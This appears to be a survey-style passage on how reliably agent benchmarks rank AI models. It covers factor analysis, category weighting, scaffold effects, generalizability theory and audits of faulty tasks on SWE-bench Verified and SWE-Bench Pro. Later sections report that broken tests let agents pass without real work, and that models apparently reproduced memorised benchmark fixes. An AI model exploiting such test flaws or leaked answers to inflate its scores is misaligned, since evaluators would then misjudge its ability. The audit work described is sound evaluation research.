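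The standard rule for choosing the number of factors keeps only one, both before and after the adjustment, so the four work benchmarks do not form a factor of their own. But three factors predict a held-out work benchmark slightly better than a plain average of the other scores does, explaining 81% of the variance rather than 77%. Zhu finds a similar gain on the eight academic benchmarks, which suggests that the scores contain some extra structure but that it isn't specific to professional work. The gain appears with linear methods but reverses with decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

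The number of factors varies between studies. Zhu reviews earlier work, including analyses that found one, three and eight factors, and attributes some of the disagreement to the rules for deciding how many factors to keep. So a claim that a benchmark measures eight abilities, for example, needs support beyond a factor count.

In the largest of these analyses, *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues used answers from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six question-answering benchmarks and no agent tasks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one in which each question depends on a general factor and a second factor specific to its benchmark. The general factor rises strongly with model size.

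Some of the specific factors have identifiable causes. The factor for IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, hardly changes with model size but is much higher for models with instruction training. This is better evidence of a specialised strength than a list of category leaders, because it links the strength to something developers did. But the benchmark labels explain only part of the remaining structure. The more flexible statistical models still fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random.

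Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by the general factor alone. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But of the roughly 40 models in the top 1%, only one stayed there. They attribute this mainly to noise and to differences in how contributors prepare their models. Some of it may also be real specialisation, since a model that owed its high average to instruction following would fall in a ranking that leaves that strength out.

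None of these analyses rules out specialised strengths among the leading systems. Suppose that across a whole field of models, general ability has a standard deviation of 15 points and specialised strengths have a standard deviation of 5. General ability then accounts for 225/250, or 90%, of the variance in true category scores. Among a few leaders whose general ability has a standard deviation of only 2 points, it accounts for 4/29, or 14%. A field that looks one-dimensional to a researcher can therefore still look specialised to a buyer comparing only the top few systems. However, the buyer would need many tasks per category to measure differences of about 5 points.

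### Two averages of the same table

If systems do have different strengths, their overall order depends on how much each category counts. A task-weighted average counts every task equally, so A leads B by 60% to 59% on the invented benchmark. A category-weighted average counts every category equally:

A: (80 + 40 + 40) / 3 = 53.3%

B: (60 + 60 + 55) / 3 = 58.3%

B now leads by 5 points. Both calculations are correct, but the first applies to a workload that is half coding, and the second to one divided equally among the three kinds of work. The margin of error for B's category-weighted lead is about 14 points, so chance could explain that lead as well.

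Benchmark designers rarely choose task counts to match anyone's workload. A category may be large because its tasks were easy to collect. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measures how evenly models perform across the subdomains of 19 language model benchmarks. Where performance was uneven, removing tasks from overrepresented subdomains changed the average scores substantially, while scores on benchmarks with more even performance were fairly stable.

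Huang made a similar change to SWE-bench Verified, giving each of its 12 repositories equal weight. This moved the scores of the 134 submissions by up to 12.0 points and changed the leader. Two submissions had tied for first at 79.2%. One of them, which used Claude 4.5 Opus, fell to 76.8%, and a submission using Doubao-Seed-Code took the lead, although its own score fell from 78.8% to 78.0%. The intervals around the two submissions' new scores overlap almost completely, so the new leader is no more certain than the old one.

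Weighting repositories equally also makes the score less precise. Each repository counts for 8.3% of the new score, so if one supplied only five issues, each of them would be worth 1.7 points instead of 0.2. A company has little reason to want this weighting unless its own work resembles the small repositories. Huang's reweighting is best read as a check on how much the order of the models depends on the mix of issues. The order depends less on the mix in other benchmarks. DataAgentBench scores moved by up to 9.2 points when every dataset counted equally, and the largest change on the Open Agent leaderboard was 2.7 points, but the leader stayed the same on both.

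### How far the weights have to move

Instead of trying one alternative set of weights, Huang calculates how small a change would remove a system's lead. The sign-flip radius is the smallest total change in category weights that brings the lead to zero:

radius = minimum of Σ |new weight − old weight|, such that Σ (new weight × lead in category) ≤ 0

For A and B, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and A's leads are 20, −20 and −15 points:

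0.5 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 − 0.2 × 15 = 1 point

Moving weight from coding to web reduces A's lead fastest. Each percentage point moved takes 0.2 points from A's advantage in coding and adds 0.2 points to its deficit in web, so the lead shrinks by 0.4 points. The lead disappears after 2.5 percentage points, when coding has 47.5% of the weight and web has 32.5%. The radius counts both the weight removed and the weight added, so it is 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05.

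A's lead over C is much more secure. They tie on web and office tasks and A is ahead in coding, so the lead disappears only if coding has no weight. Removing coding's weight means moving half of the total weight, which gives a radius of 1. A beats D in every category, so no choice of weights could make them tie, and the radius is infinite.

The radius treats the category scores as exact, even though B's 20-point lead on web tasks has a margin of error of nearly 25 points. A small radius shows that the ranking depends on the mix of tasks, but a large one supports the ranking only if the category results are precise.

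For a buyer whose non-coding work is split roughly evenly between web and office tasks, A scores higher if coding makes up more than about 47% of the total work, and B scores higher otherwise.

### Systems with no results in a category

Reweighting requires results for every system in every category. Suppose A had skipped the web tasks. It would have scored 48 out of 70, or 69%, on the tasks it attempted, 9 points higher than its score on the full benchmark. If the leaderboard counted the missing tasks as failures, A would score 48%. Neither figure is comparable with B's 59%.

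In AgentRewardBench, human experts judged recorded runs by four web agents. According to Huang, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate on WebArena, and GPT-4o had the highest on AssistantBench and VisualWebArena. Llama 3.3 had no runs on VisualWebArena, which requires agents to interpret images, so ranking all four agents with any weighting that includes that benchmark would require guessing how Llama would have done.

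Huang therefore compared the agents on the groups of tasks that all four had attempted. With those groups weighted equally, Claude's success rate fell from 33.9% to 30.0% and GPT-4o's from 32.8% to 27.6%, but the order of the four agents did not change. This comparison is fair to all four, but it leaves out visual tasks, where a different agent led.

Another approach fills the gaps with a statistical model. In *ONEBench to Test Them All*, Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024) use the results on each question to rank the models that attempted it. They then give every model a single strength score, chosen to make the observed rankings as likely as possible. They report that the overall ranking held up well even with 95% of the measurements missing. But because each model gets only one score, the method assumes that a model would do about as well in a missing category as its other results suggest.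 That assumption fails when a developer leaves out the category in which its model is unusually weak.

### Ranking by average and ranking by wins

Categories with equal weight can still have unequal influence on the ranking. On the invented benchmark, the four models' scores have a standard deviation of 25 points in coding, 16 in web and 14 in office work, so coding has the most influence on the category-weighted ranking as well. Designers can correct for this by dividing each category's scores by their standard deviation, but the result then depends on which models are included, as it does with AgentBench's formula.

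Ranking by wins prevents one category with a wide spread from dominating the overall result. The models are ranked in each category, and a model's overall position depends on how often it finishes ahead of the others. B beats A by two categories to one, however large A's lead in coding is. But this method also discards useful information about the size of each lead, so B gets full credit for two leads that could both be due to chance.

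Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare such rankings to elections, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. In one of their examples, three models compete on nine tasks:

| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after a fourth model enters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

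At first, models 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins each. After model 4 enters, model 2 has 19 wins and model 1 has 16. The order of models 1, 2 and 3 on each task has not changed, but model 2 now leads because it finished ahead of model 4 more often than model 1 did.

Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, implies that any ranking method of this kind has some such defect. If there are at least three models and the tasks could rank them in any way, no method that uses only those rankings can meet three conditions at once: a model that beats another on every task is ranked above it, no single task decides the whole ranking, and the order of two models doesn't depend on which others are included.

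Adding other models doesn't change the averages of models A and B, but averages are sensitive to the scale of each task. Zhang and Hardt imagine replacing a share of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order, which amounts to giving the task less weight. They then search for the combination of these changes that disturbs the overall ranking most.

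They find that the more a benchmark's tasks disagree about the order of models, the easier its ranking is to disturb. Across benchmarks that use averages, disagreement correlates with instability at 0.96 or 0.77, depending on how they measure the change in ranking. For benchmarks that use wins, which they disturb by adding weaker models, the correlations are 0.61 and 0.50. Diversity therefore trades off against stability. A benchmark made of near-identical tasks has a stable ranking but covers little, and varying the tasks to cover more makes the ranking depend on how the designers combine the results.

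The search looks for the worst case and can randomise nearly all the answers on some tasks, so it measures more instability than a typical change of weights would cause. But even when at least half of the answers on each task had to stay intact, one model on the OpenLLM benchmark could still move by 45% of the length of the ranking.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply that real results are more orderly than the theorem allows for. They study 57 school and professional subjects, treating measures such as accuracy and speed as votes on the models within each subject. On formal logic questions, however, a majority of three measures ranked GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. They found a cycle like this in 51 of the subjects by trying different sets of measures.

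Majority voting cannot produce cycles, however, if the models can be arranged in a single order so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues tested, 1,426 met this condition in every subject. A designer can check for this condition before ranking models by majority vote. An agent benchmark may well fail the check if many of its categories have models that truly specialise in them.

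### One average for a stated mix of work

A single average is easiest to defend when someone has stated the work it represents. If a company knows that 30% of its tasks involve coding, 40% the web and 30% office work, and the benchmark's tasks resemble its own, an average weighted by those shares estimates how many of its tasks each model would complete. The estimate is 52% for A and 58.5% for B. The company can compare the models on these figures without deciding which is better in general, even though A leads in coding.

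*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines coding and reasoning results using explicit operational weights of 14.9% and 85.1%. Another user could apply different weights to the same category results. Huang accepts a plain average as a valid description of success on the tasks in the benchmark. The average can mislead a reader who uses it to rank models for a different mix of work.

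A general index is less suited to this purpose because its weights come from statistical patterns in the scores, not from anyone's workload. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may score low on its general index despite being very capable in their field. In its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. The mathematics score is more useful to a buyer who needs only mathematics.

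Choosing a system by its average score also assumes that the buyer will use it for everything. If a company could send coding tasks to A and the rest to B, it would complete 69% of the tasks on the original benchmark, compared with 60% for A alone. Some of that gain may be luck, because picking the highest score in each category favours models that happened to do well on those tasks. If five equal models each solved 60% of tasks, and each category had 20 tasks, the top scores in each category would average about 73%, but sending new tasks to the top scorers would still solve only 60%. A company can check for this by choosing its specialists on half of the tasks and measuring their combined success on the other half.

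## Comparisons across scaffolds and benchmarks: what the ranking is a ranking of

The order of models on a benchmark can depend on the scaffold as well as the mix of task categories. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is more than twice the 3.6 points between first and tenth place on SWE-bench Verified. A different scaffold can change the order of the models only if it helps some more than others.

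### Five models in four scaffolds

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in each of four scaffolds on three benchmarks. These are the percentages of tasks solved on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | 41.3 | 11.1 | 3.2 |
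| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | 42.9 | 17.5 | 9.5 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | 31.7 | 11.1 | 6.3 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

In every scaffold, the scores span at least 42 points, Kimi comes fourth, and DeepSeek comes last. But Claude leads GPT by 7.9 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30.2 points in PI.

Each system attempted each task once, so some of this is chance. If we ignore the pairing of tasks, Claude's lead in OpenHands has a margin of error of about 17 points, so Claude may not be ahead there. But the gap between the two models changes by 38 points from OpenHands to PI, with a margin of error of about 24 points, so the scaffold probably does affect how far apart the models are. The 38-point change is likely an overestimate, because it is the largest of its kind in the table.

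Agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the five models, measured by Kendall's tau, averages 0.78 on Terminal-Bench 4, but only 0.47 on ALE-CLI, a set of professional tasks, and 0.40 on TUA-Bench, a set of general terminal tasks. On the latter two benchmarks, the models' scores within any one scaffold span less than 15 points, so chance can reorder them more easily. First place is more stable, since GPT-6 Astra leads in 10 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark.

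The run records explain some of the differences. OpenHands stops a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failed action. It stopped 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi had repeatedly sent an edit command without its required content. Only one of the 55 scored above zero. Kimi's best score on each of the three benchmarks came in openJiuwen, and Li and colleagues attribute this partly to how openJiuwen handles such errors. A weakness in formatting tool calls can therefore lower a model's score much more in one scaffold than in another.

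### Scaffold changes and reruns

Repeating a run in the same scaffold also changes results. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three scaffolds, with reruns as a control. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%.

A few pairings of model and scaffold stood out. On 445 easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode does not continue a response that reaches the length limit. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in one of the other scaffolds. The four models that Liu and Han ran on the easier tasks still ranked in the same order in all three scaffolds. Their scores range from about 70% to about 94%, so a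 shift of 9 points did not move any model past another.

Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on their scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, and the results went against its preregistered prediction that they would. On the harder questions, excluding runs affected by a software fault, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 points, more than it changed the accuracy of the smaller Claude models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) crossed ten models with seven scaffolds and found that stronger models varied less between scaffolds when a score of 0.8 counted as a pass (a correlation of −0.73), but not when only full credit did (0.16).

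### Dividing up the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others developed for human tests, treats a result as the sum of several effects and estimates how much variance each contributes. The analyst then decides which effects are signal for a particular claim and which are noise.

Hardy and colleagues use it to ask how reliably a benchmark ranks models. Suppose each model's score is an average over T tasks and S scaffolds. The reliability of the ranking is

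reliability = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model×task)/T + σ²(model×scaffold)/S + σ²(rest)/(T × S)]

The terms have the following meanings:

- σ²(model) is the variance between models in their average performance over all tasks and scaffolds of the kind tested. This is the signal.
- σ²(model×task) comes from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks. More tasks average it out.
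- σ²(model×scaffold) comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds. More scaffolds average it out, but more tasks do not.
- σ²(rest) is chance variation between runs, together with anything peculiar to one model on one task in one scaffold.

The formula leaves out how hard the tasks are and how good each scaffold is on average. Both affect every model equally, as long as all the models are tested on the same tasks in the same scaffolds.

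As the number of tasks grows without limit, the two terms divided by T shrink to zero. The reliability then approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model×scaffold)/S]

If both variances equal 1 and there are two scaffolds, the reliability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 0.67, no matter how many tasks there are. The next table adds a model×task variance of 1 and a remaining variance of 3.3 to this example.

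| Tasks | One scaffold | Two scaffolds | Four scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Going from one scaffold to two raises the reliability far more than multiplying the number of tasks by ten.

The ceiling applies only to claims about models. For a claim about systems, scaffold effects count as signal, so enough tasks would bring the reliability close to 1.

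### Reliability on public leaderboards

Hardy and colleagues applied this method to 30,859 runs from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 in Harbor-Index, a newer collection of hard tasks. The nine leaderboard benchmarks supplied nearly all the runs and covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Their estimated reliabilities are as follows.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Systems | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
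|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 34 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 17 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 19 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 23 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 24 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 13 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 21 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
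| AssistantBench | 33 | 18 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 13 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability for ranking systems is high on every benchmark, but reliability for ranking models varies widely. Adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. Reliability for models is lowest on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks and tests agents on live websites. It is highest on CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks and asks agents to reproduce published research.

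Reliability is the square of the correlation between measured and ideal scores, so these two extremes correspond to correlations of about 0.38 and 0.92. Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two scaffolds would agree about the same models on the same tasks. That agreement ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947).

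The published reliabilities for models appear to describe a ranking made with one scaffold, even though each benchmark has two or three. On most of the benchmarks, these reliabilities nearly equal the agreement between scaffolds (0.148 and 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web), and the formulas produce that result only when S, the number of scaffolds, is 1. With unlimited tasks, averaging over two scaffolds instead of one would raise reliability from 0.89 to 0.94 on CORE-Bench Hard, but only from 0.15 to 0.27 on Online-Mind2Web, where reaching 0.75 would take about 17 scaffolds.

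### How far to trust these estimates

Estimating how well models suit different scaffolds requires running the same models in more than one. USACO, a set of programming contest problems, has 13 models, two scaffolds and 14 systems, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of the 24 models did. The method is Bayesian, so it starts from assumptions about how large each variance could be and adjusts them to fit the data. On these two benchmarks, too few models ran in both scaffolds to change the assumptions about model×scaffold variance much, so the results are weak evidence about whether changing the scaffold would reorder the models.

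The scaffolds are not a random sample either, although the formula treats them as one. Usually one is general-purpose and another was built for the benchmark. The formula also treats the tasks as a random sample, so "unlimited tasks" means unlimited tasks built and graded in the same way as the existing ones.

Kapoor and colleagues, who created the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, excluded a few-shot scaffold on τ-bench Airline from their analysis because data leakage had invalidated its results. Hardy and colleagues list a few-shot scaffold among the three for that benchmark. If Hardy and colleagues used the same runs, some of the differences they estimate between scaffolds come from leaked data.

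Srinivasan and Menzies could not separate any pair of systems on SciCode, yet Hardy and colleagues estimate its reliability at 0.975 for systems and 0.811 for models. The two analyses use different scales. Hardy and colleagues work with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), on which the difference between 2% and 8% is as large as the difference between 50% and 81%. Every model in their SciCode data scored below 10%, so small differences in percentage points became large differences in log-odds. They report that the log-odds scale produces higher reliabilities on benchmarks with many low scores, SciCode in particular.

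Small samples of models can also make reliability estimates nearly useless. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalizability theory to five models, four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks. The estimated reliability was 0.251, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879.

### When the order survives a change of scaffold

Other evidence suggests that model rankings are steadier than the lowest of these reliabilities imply. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran each of nine models on 82 tasks in two scaffolds. All nine used Terminus-2, and the second scaffold was Codex for GPT-5.5, Gemini CLI for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Code for the rest. Of the 36 pairs of models, 33 kept their order, and the top four were the same in both rankings.

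Changing the scaffold affected the spread of scores more than the order of the models. Scores spanned 17 points in Terminus-2 and 26 in the other scaffolds. Moving from Terminus-2 to Codex raised GPT-5.5's score by 8.5 points, while moving from Terminus-2 to Claude Code lowered Kimi K2.6's by 2.4. A leaderboard that lets each company use its own scaffold may therefore show a wider spread than the same models would have in a shared one.

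In a larger experiment with eight models and 54 benchmarks, Shi and colleagues found that the range of the model effects was 5.2 times the range of the scaffold effects, and concluded that the model matters more than the scaffold. This is probably true for a set of models that runs from the tiny GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, but the ratio compares average effects. When all the models use the same scaffold, its average effect changes every score by the same amount, so it can't change their order. The order can change only if the scaffold affects some models more than others, and the ratio doesn't include this model×scaffold interaction.

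*Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimated each model's ability on Terminal-Bench 2.0 separately from the effect of its scaffold. These estimates correlated at 0.974 with abilities estimated from one fixed scaffold. The paper warns that the correlation may be so high because the average model ran in only about three scaffolds, including the fixed one.

All these results are compatible with low reliability on some benchmarks, because reliability depends on how far apart the models are. For example, if the fit between model and scaffold shifts scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 12 points, reliability with one scaffold is at most 144/169, or 0.85. Among leading models whose true averages have a standard deviation of 3 points, it is at most 9/34, or 0.26. Results from one scaffold can therefore preserve the broad order of a field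 but be of little help in choosing between the leaders.

Ndzomga used a subset of tasks to reproduce rankings of systems rather than of their underlying models. A subset can reproduce the order of systems even if the order of the models changes from one scaffold to the next.

### Pooling benchmarks

To find out which model is the better agent in general, people usually look at several benchmarks. The choice of benchmark is then another condition that can favour some models. In the formula for this broader claim, advantages specific to one benchmark count as noise, and their variance is divided by the number of benchmarks.

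Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Most of the gain would come from averaging out advantages that a model has only on one benchmark, or only in one scaffold on that benchmark. They estimate that these advantages have a variance of about 0.57 on the log-odds scale, compared with about 0.61 for the persistent differences between models. Averaging over nine benchmarks would cut the 0.57 to 0.06.

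Some models work better with a particular scaffold across all benchmarks, and adding more benchmarks cannot remove the variance of about 0.13 that this causes. These estimates imply that a ranking based on only one scaffold would have a reliability of about 0.82, even with unlimited benchmarks and tasks.

Pooling can also save money. The full set of runs on the nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000, while running 14 tasks per benchmark would cost about $8,100, with a projected reliability of 0.71. When Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, the resulting rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking. But the same model came first in only 83% of the draws, so a small sample is better for ranking all the models than for identifying the best one.

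The benefit also depends on which benchmarks are pooled. Removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced the reliability of the pooled ranking more than removing any other benchmark, and most of its contribution came from the scaffold built specially for it. A benchmark adds little if it ranks models in much the same order as one already in the pool. Shi and colleagues selected 12 of 54 benchmarks and found that each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with at least one of the 12.

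### Agreement with outside benchmarks

Pooling produces an estimate of each model's effect, adjusted for the tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks on which it ran. Hardy and colleagues checked whether this estimate predicts the order of models on four other agent benchmarks better than a plain average of scores does. Two of the four overlap with benchmarks in the pool, so they removed the overlapping benchmark before those comparisons. The table gives Kendall's tau with each outside benchmark.

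| Outside benchmark | Models | Plain average | Adjusted effect | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (tool calls) | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 | −0.56 to 1.11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0 to 0.82 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 | −0.05 to 0.50 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0 to 1.23 |

The adjustment raises the average tau from 0.463 to 0.789. This is encouraging because tau rises on all four benchmarks, but the samples are very small. The six models on τ²-bench make 15 pairs, and the adjustment raises the number in the right order from 10 to 14. None of the four intervals excludes zero. In an analysis that combines 52 results from all four benchmarks, the two correlations are closer, at 0.43 and 0.63.

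Only nine of the 54 models ran on every benchmark, so a model's plain average partly reflects how easy its benchmarks were. The adjustment corrects for this as well as for scaffolds, and the benchmark correction alone might account for much of the improvement.

Agreement with other benchmarks is evidence that the differences between models extend beyond one test. It is weaker evidence about what those differences are, because benchmarks can share faults. When Shi and colleagues had people review the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, the reviewers rejected about a third as broken. For example, the tests for one SWE-bench Pro task required particular labels and log messages that were not in the instructions.

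Generalizability theory cannot detect a fault shared by every scaffold and benchmark, because it treats any advantage that recurs across them and across tasks as signal. If they all penalised malformed tool calls equally, the formatting differences between the five equally good programming models in the earlier example would count towards σ²(model). Pooling more such benchmarks would make the ranking more reliable, but it would still reflect formatting rather than programming ability.

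### What a designer can claim about models

A benchmark designer who runs every model in the same scaffold can claim to separate the models in that scaffold. If each model runs in its own company's scaffold, the designer can claim only to separate combinations of model and scaffold. The 16-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on OfficeEval is a difference between two such combinations.

A claim about models that extends beyond one scaffold requires testing the same models in several scaffolds, with reruns to show how much of any change is due to chance. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra led DeepSeek V4 Pro by at least 42 points in all four scaffolds that Li and colleagues tested, which strongly supports the claim that it is better at such tasks. The claim that GPT-6 Astra is better than Claude Opus 5 is less secure, because its results ranged from 30 points ahead to 8 points behind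 across the scaffolds.

A stable ranking is not enough to show that a model passes a fixed threshold, because changing the scaffold can raise or lower every score. Hardy and colleagues also estimated that the scores themselves were less reliable than the ranking on all nine benchmarks, with reliability near zero on several. A company that needs an agent to solve 80% of its requests should therefore test the model in the scaffold it intends to use.

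## Re-scoring experiments and audits: whether the spread survives a change of grading or conditions

Researchers can test what a ranking depends on by swapping scaffolds, repairing faulty tasks, regrading finished runs with a different grader, or rerunning the agents on better machines or with more tokens. If a gap between two models reflects the ability that a benchmark is meant to measure, it should remain after changes unrelated to that ability.

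### Faulty tasks and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Faulty tasks that no model can pass shrink real differences in score. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, and two models solve 60% and 50% of the rest. They score 42% and 35% overall, so a 10-point gap becomes 7 points. Faulty tasks can also create a false gap. If two equally good models take this benchmark and only one has somehow learned what the faulty tests accept, that model could lead by as much as 30 points.

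Zhu and colleagues reported that an agent returning nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, and they drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help designers catch such faults. Its questions about task validity include whether each task starts in a clean environment, whether the agent can access the answers, and whether an automatic solver can complete the task. The questions about outcome validity depend on the kind of grader. For example, a grader that searches the agent's reply for a phrase should not accept a reply that lists every possible answer. Test inputs should also be able to reveal mistakes. The ReLU function turns every negative number into zero, so a program that always returns zero would pass a test that uses only negative numbers.

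They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. KernelBench, which tests how well agents write fast code for graphics processors, overstated agents' ability to write correct code by 31 percentage points. On SWE-Lancer, which received a perfect discrimination score from the Benchmark Health Index, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the freelance jobs.

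Faults like these distort the ranking only if they help some systems more than others. Finding out requires checking which systems pass the faulty tasks.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six engineers had independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The most common flaw was a test that required details the task description never mentioned. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.

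Because OpenAI started from o3's failures, its review was suited to finding tests that reject correct work. It would have missed most tests that accept wrong work, since o3 would usually have passed those.

Some systems pass the flawed tasks, which OpenAI describes as extremely difficult or impossible. Between them, the top ten systems on the public leaderboard solved about 455 of the 500 tasks. Only about 418 tasks are outside the flawed group, so at least 35 or so of the tasks they solved must be flawed.

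Memory may explain some of these passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but that came from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, more than the 3.6 points between first and tenth place on the leaderboard. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so all three had evidently seen part of the benchmark in training. The ranking would be wrong only if some models gained more from this than others, which OpenAI did not measure.

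OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), and withdrew its recommendation.

The audit began with an automated filter, which read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, with access to its code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The true figure could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

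The tasks had four kinds of fault: tests that were too strict, descriptions that left out requirements, descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour, and tests that checked too little. The last kind inflates scores and the others mostly lower them, so a model can pass a broken task. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks. If the 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, and the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in only about 69 tasks, so the model also passed at least 36 tasks with other faults. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or the engineers may have judged the tasks too harshly.

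### Stricter tests for the same patches

OpenAI's audits count faulty tasks, but they don't show how the order of the models would change if those tasks were removed. Regrading the same patches with better tests comes closer to showing this. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-ABS* for the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. They first had a language model write tests for lines of code that matter to the fix but that the original tests never ran. They then had a model write incorrect patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them.

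In one task, the software had to convert a password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. In all, the new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The second-placed agent took the lead, although its score also fell, from 77.4% to 65.4%.

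Dong and colleagues ran a control that makes this less convincing as evidence that weak tests had produced the wrong order. Under the same strengthened tests, the median agent lost 17.7% of its passes, and 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs in the top 30 that had not been exactly tied swapped places. When they instead deleted the same share of each agent's passes at random, about 8 pairs again swapped, with a 95% range of 4 to 11. The original gaps between neighbours were so small that almost any change of this size would reorder them.

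An earlier study, *UTBoost* (2025), added tests and corrected the program that reads test results, and reported that 11 of 45 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard changed. The top two agents, which had scored 55% and 54.2%, both fell to 53.6%. The study didn't compare these changes with the effect of random deletion, so the number of changed positions doesn't show whether the old tests had favoured particular agents.

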